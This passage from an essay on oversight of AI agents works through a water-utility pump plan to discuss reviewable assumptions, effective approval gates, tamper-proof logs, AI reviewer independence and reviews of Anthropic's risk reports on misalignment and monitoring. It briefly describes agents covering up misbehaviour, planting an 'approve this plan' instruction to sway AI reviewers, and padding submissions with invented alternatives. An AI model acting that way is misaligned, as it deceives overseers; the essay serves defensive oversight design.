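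Software could make the same comparison if the submission also recorded when the plan relies on each assumption. The period of use has to fit inside the period of validity, just as one side's guaranteed range has to fit inside the other side's assumed range in an interface control document. Here the reserve calculation applies the demand figure to the hours from 5 to 9 a.m., but the figure is valid only from midnight to 5 a.m.

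The purpose of the requirement shows which demand figure is right. "Four hours' supply" could mean four hours at the current rate or at the rate expected over those hours. Suppose the utility chose four hours because a crew may need that long to repair a failed pump. If the pumps fail to restart at 5 a.m., the tank must supply the town until 9, so the plan should use morning demand. An agent that traced the plan only to the wording of the rule could comply with that wording and still not store enough water to last through the repair.

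Rerunning the agent's calculation would not reveal the problem, because the arithmetic is correct: 4 × 500 is 2,000. The reviewer needs the original meter readings for the whole day, which might even show that the plan works. If hourly demand between 5 and 9 a.m. were 600, 900, 900 and 800 m³, the town would need 3,200 m³ and the tank would hold enough. The submission shows only that the agent has not established that the tank holds enough.

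The entry for alternatives is also poor. The agent compared its plan with doing nothing, which makes almost any plan look good, and did not mention the option of restarting earlier.

| Restart at | Left in the tank | Margin over 3,600 m³ |
|---|---|---|
| 5:00 | 3,500 m³ | 100 m³ short |
| 4:48 | 3,600 m³ | None |
| 4:30 | 3,750 m³ | 150 m³ |
| 4:00 | 4,000 m³ | 400 m³ |

If electricity costs the same all night, restarting at 4:30 keeps 90 per cent of the saving. A reviewer who saw this option would probably ask what could justify waiting another half-hour.

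### Stopping when something goes wrong

Restarting the pumps as soon as the tank falls to 3,700 m³ is better than restarting them at 5 a.m., because a fixed time doesn't help if a main bursts at 2 a.m. On a normal night, the tank reaches that level at 4:36. If the pumps take ten minutes to start, the town uses another 83 m³ in the meantime, which leaves 3,617 m³. If the tank had held only 5,200 m³ at midnight, the pumps would restart at 3 a.m.

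This rule leaves 100 m³ for the ten-minute startup, so it too works only while demand stays at or below 600 m³/h. The submission should include that figure so the operator knows when to stop relying on the rule.

The rule should not depend on a person responding promptly. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and somebody began looking at it three minutes later. The run still continued for another two and a half hours. In that time, the town would use 1,250 m³ at the night rate.

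Recovery should not depend on the agent either. Jarmak describes an incident in which the same fault could reach both a database and the data for restoring it. The pumps would have a similar weakness if the agent sent its "stop" and "restart" commands over the same network link. If that link failed at 1 a.m., a level switch wired to the pumps would still restart them. The rehearsal in the table tests this by disconnecting the agent.

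Some commands also do more damage when an agent repeats them. Suppose an agent tells a controller to cut the water pressure by 10 per cent, then crashes before recording the change. A replacement agent sees an unfinished step and sends the command again, which lowers the pressure to 81 per cent of its original value. Jarmak proposes giving each operation an identifier that stays the same when an agent retries it, so the controller can recognise the repeat.

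The list of systems touched should go beyond "three pumps and their controller", because stopping pumps may lower the pressure in streets on high ground, and restarting them too quickly may send a surge through old pipes. A reviewer can compare the list with the agent's login permissions. If the agent can also change the chlorine dose, the submission should explain why it needs to, or the utility should remove the permission. Under Jarmak's scheme, an agent earns wider authority one step at a time within one class of action. A good record in one class doesn't count towards another, so a year of successful pump schedules would not entitle the agent to adjust the chlorine.

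### Running only what the reviewer approved

Suppose the reviewer rejects the 5 a.m. restart and approves a plan with the level rule. A hash can be used to check that the approved version is the one that runs. It is a short code computed from a file, and in practice it changes if anyone alters a single character. The reviewer's approval contains the plan's hash, and at midnight the pump controller computes the hash again and does not start if the two differ. In Jarmak's scheme, a verdict likewise applies to one version of the work, and a corrected version gets a new identity and needs a new verdict.

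A matching hash is of little use if the plan is vague. If the file contained only the sentence "manage the pumps economically", anything the agent did overnight would count as following the plan. The steps have to be specific enough for someone to tell when the agent departs from them.

An unchanged plan can also become unsafe when conditions change, so Jarmak ties each verdict to the environment as well as the version. For the pumps, the approval could require at least 5,000 m³ in the tank at midnight and no fire or burst main in progress.

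The controller itself has to enforce the review decision. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate, which controls whether work can proceed, from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the work. The controller also has to enforce the withdrawal of an approval, because the agent may keep sending commands if the operator's cancellation doesn't reach it. The controller can check the approval number on every command and ignore commands whose approval is no longer valid. A utility can test this enforcement on a spare controller by rejecting a plan and then trying to run it.

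After a plan is carried out, the reviewer needs to know what happened. Rein argues that people who treat AI systems as possible adversaries should regard the systems' transcripts, reasoning and reports as untrusted input. The software that records and displays an agent's work then becomes critical to security. Rein thinks current AI systems are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, and recent incidents left a good deal of evidence, but that evidence is useful only if the agent can't change it.

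For the pumps, the tank level should go from the sensor straight to a log that the agent can read but not edit. The agent can still summarize the night, and people will probably read the summary first. Jarmak recommends keeping the original record permanently and deriving summaries from it, so that anyone who doubts a summary can produce another.

### Keeping the submission short

An AI agent could meet the other eight obligations with 400 pages about one night's pumping. At 200 words a minute, a reviewer with half an hour can read 6,000 words, or about 12 pages. The agent should therefore use the first page or two for every entry that could change the decision, and link each entry to its evidence. For the pump plan, those pages should include the tank level, the demand figure with its hours, the restart rule, the 600 m³/h limit and the alternative restart times.

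It is harder to settle who should decide which entries could change the decision. If the agent chooses, it may leave out what it has misunderstood. The reviewer could set the headings in advance and have software reject any submission that leaves one empty. Formal code inspections have long had entry criteria of this kind, as Kamalı and colleagues recount, so that inspectors don't waste time on unfinished work. The agent may still write nonsense under a heading, but the reviewer at least knows where to look for it.

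### How withheld evidence changed a verdict

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a much larger submission. In 186 pages, the company argues that its AI models pose little risk of catastrophe. The part on misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) has eight numbered claims, a list of limitations and a section on matters outside its scope. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and claim 7 is that the analysis of threats is sufficient. The numbering makes it easier for a reviewer to dispute one claim and ask what else depends on it.

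Anthropic withheld some of the evidence from the public version of its Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but redacted nothing.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. Examples missing from the public version had led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident its methods would detect a higher risk.

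So the withheld examples didn't change the conclusion, but they did change the reasons for believing it. This matters because strong monitoring might keep a more capable model safe, whereas an argument that relies on models being weak fails as soon as they improve. Someone who read only the public version could reasonably have expected the conclusion to hold for longer than the reviewers did.

In another case, evidence about the pace of AI research affected the reviewer's verdict. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report said AI had "not yet" sped up the company's research by a factor of 2. The private version said a speed-up above 2 was plausible, and one of its indicators implied 1.97. The public wording would fit a speed-up of 1.1 as well as 1.97, and a reader deciding how much to worry would want to know which it was. METR's *Review of the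 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version and much other internal data. It agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers of the reviews face a similar problem. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The reviewers responded by publishing a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. This is a good model for a submission that has to keep something confidential. The submission can list what is missing, why it is missing, and which reviewer has seen it.

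A reviewer with access can also improve a submission. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then wrote an updated review in anticipation of changes to the public report.

### Human and AI reviewers

A person can't read everything an agent records. If 20 sensors at the water utility each take a reading every second, the log for five hours contains 360,000 readings. An AI reviewer could examine all of them, but AI also adds to the volume of material to review. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research in which code reviewers received more AI-written changes than they could absorb, and the people submitting the changes might not fully understand them. An operator who forwards an agent's pump plan may likewise be unable to answer a reviewer's questions about it.

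The drawback is that an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI proposer. Drexler's model separates roles, but he notes that one very capable model could fill several of them, and he asks for evaluators that are diverse and independent. The reason is clear from the chance that two reviewers both miss a fault:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses)

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, adding the second reviewer reduces the share of faults missed from 20 per cent to 4 per cent. If the second misses 70 per cent of the faults that the first misses, because they learned from the same material, the share falls only to 14 per cent.

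When Choudhuri and colleagues used AI to classify survey answers, they guarded against this by choosing three models from different companies, so that one family's biases would not dominate. The models' agreement with each other averaged 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their combined classification agreed with human researchers at 0.81 on a sample of 70 answers. These are different statistics on different samples, so they are only weak evidence that the models agreed with each other more than with people.

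High agreement is a poor reason to trust a panel of AI reviewers. Jarmak gives the example of two graders that pass everything, so they agree 100 per cent of the time but never find a fault. A better test is to plant faults like the one in the pump plan and count how many the panel finds. Anthropic's risk report includes a review of its misalignment argument by Claude, the company's own model. Such a review may find real errors, but it is not independent, because the report is about Claude models.

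AI reviewers also read text that the proposer wrote, and a proposer could plant instructions in it. A model might follow an instruction such as "approve this plan" in a pump log, even though a person would find it suspicious. This is another reason to treat an agent's records as untrusted input.

Structured records help both human and AI reviewers. Ordinary software can catch the pump fault if the record has separate fields. In free text, an AI reviewer has to infer the hours of validity, and a tired person may skip them.

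It seems sensible to start with the checks that take the least effort, as many software projects already do. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which over 90 per cent of the GitHub projects examined used services that automatically build and test changes, catching simple failures before a person looks. For the pumps, software would check the fields and ranges, and then AI reviewers of different origins would read the whole submission and flag doubtful entries. A person would decide on those and also check a few unflagged entries, since the AI reviewers may all have missed the same thing. The person may also know something unrecorded, such as the new laundry's 4 a.m. start.

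### What European law requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires some of these records for an AI system as a whole, but not for each plan it makes. The developer of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation before selling it. Annex IV requires this documentation to include the key design choices, "the rationale and assumptions made", and any trade-offs made to comply with the Act. Other parts of the Act require high-risk systems to log events automatically and to let the people overseeing them interrupt their operation.

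The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the supply of water. Its preamble gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example of a safety component. An agent that stops pumps to save money might not count as one, even though a mistake could leave a town without water.

If the pump agent did count, its developer would have to document why the agent uses a demand forecast and what it assumes about the sensors. The documentation would not contain the plan for a particular night or the 500 m³/h figure. Its main readers are regulators and the bodies that assess products, so the night operator might never see it. England's rules for tall buildings are closer to what a plan reviewer needs, because they require reasons for each project.

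An amendment also postponed these high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as water supply, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Cost, delay and hollow submissions

Reviewing every plan could cost more than the plans save. If stopping the pumps saves €100 a night and a proper review costs €300, reviewing each night's plan would lose €200. The utility could instead approve the class of plans once, with fixed limits: at least 5,000 m³ at midnight, a restart at 3,700 m³ and demand of no more than 600 m³/h. The agent would need a new review only for a plan outside those limits. The approval should expire after, say, a year, because a new factory could push night demand above 600 m³/h.

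Delay can also do harm. In England, residents are waiting for safer cladding while the building regulator considers the plans. The acceptable delay depends on what happens in the meantime. If nobody approves the pump plan by midnight, the pumps keep running and the utility pays for some electricity. If a main bursts, the utility loses water every minute, so the agent needs authority in advance to close certain valves, with a review the next morning. That authority should cover only reversible actions.

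An AI system can also fill all nine entries with fluent text that means very little. Choudhuri and colleagues cite evidence that agents now write much of the documentation for software, and that teams often merge it with little human review. The compliance tests help because they check how the system behaves, such as whether a disconnected pump restarts or a protected log can be edited, regardless of how well the entries are written. The rejected alternatives are easier to fake, since an agent can invent weak options to make its own plan look better.

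Random checks are one defence. Suppose a submission has 40 entries, 8 of them hollow, and the reviewer examines 5 chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one hollow entry is

1 − C(32, 5)/C(40, 5) ≈ 0.69

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Examining 10 entries raises it to 92 per cent. But if only one entry is wrong, examining 5 finds it just one time in eight. Random checks therefore expose careless submissions better than a single bad assumption. To find that, the reviewer should start with the figures that would sink the plan if they were wrong. In the pump plan, an error of 20 per cent in the morning demand matters far more than the same error in the price of electricity.

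The hardest objection is that no person can understand some plans. An AI system might control 200 pumps and 30 tanks with a schedule that saves a lot of money but follows no pattern anyone can see. Drexler would presumably reply that reviewers need to understand the proposed actions, not how the models arrived at them. Reviewers can set a minimum level for every tank, have trusted software check the schedule against those levels, and require switches that restart the pumps. If people can state a requirement exactly, reviewers may need only a certificate that the plan meets it.

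This works for dangers that somebody can describe in advance as a limit. It doesn't solve the informed oversight problem, because nobody would think to set a limit against a flaw they can't recognise. If nobody understands a plan and it can't be undone, the safest course is to reject it, following Drexler's remark. The utility would lose some good plans that way, and would lose more as AI systems found more good plans that people couldn't follow.
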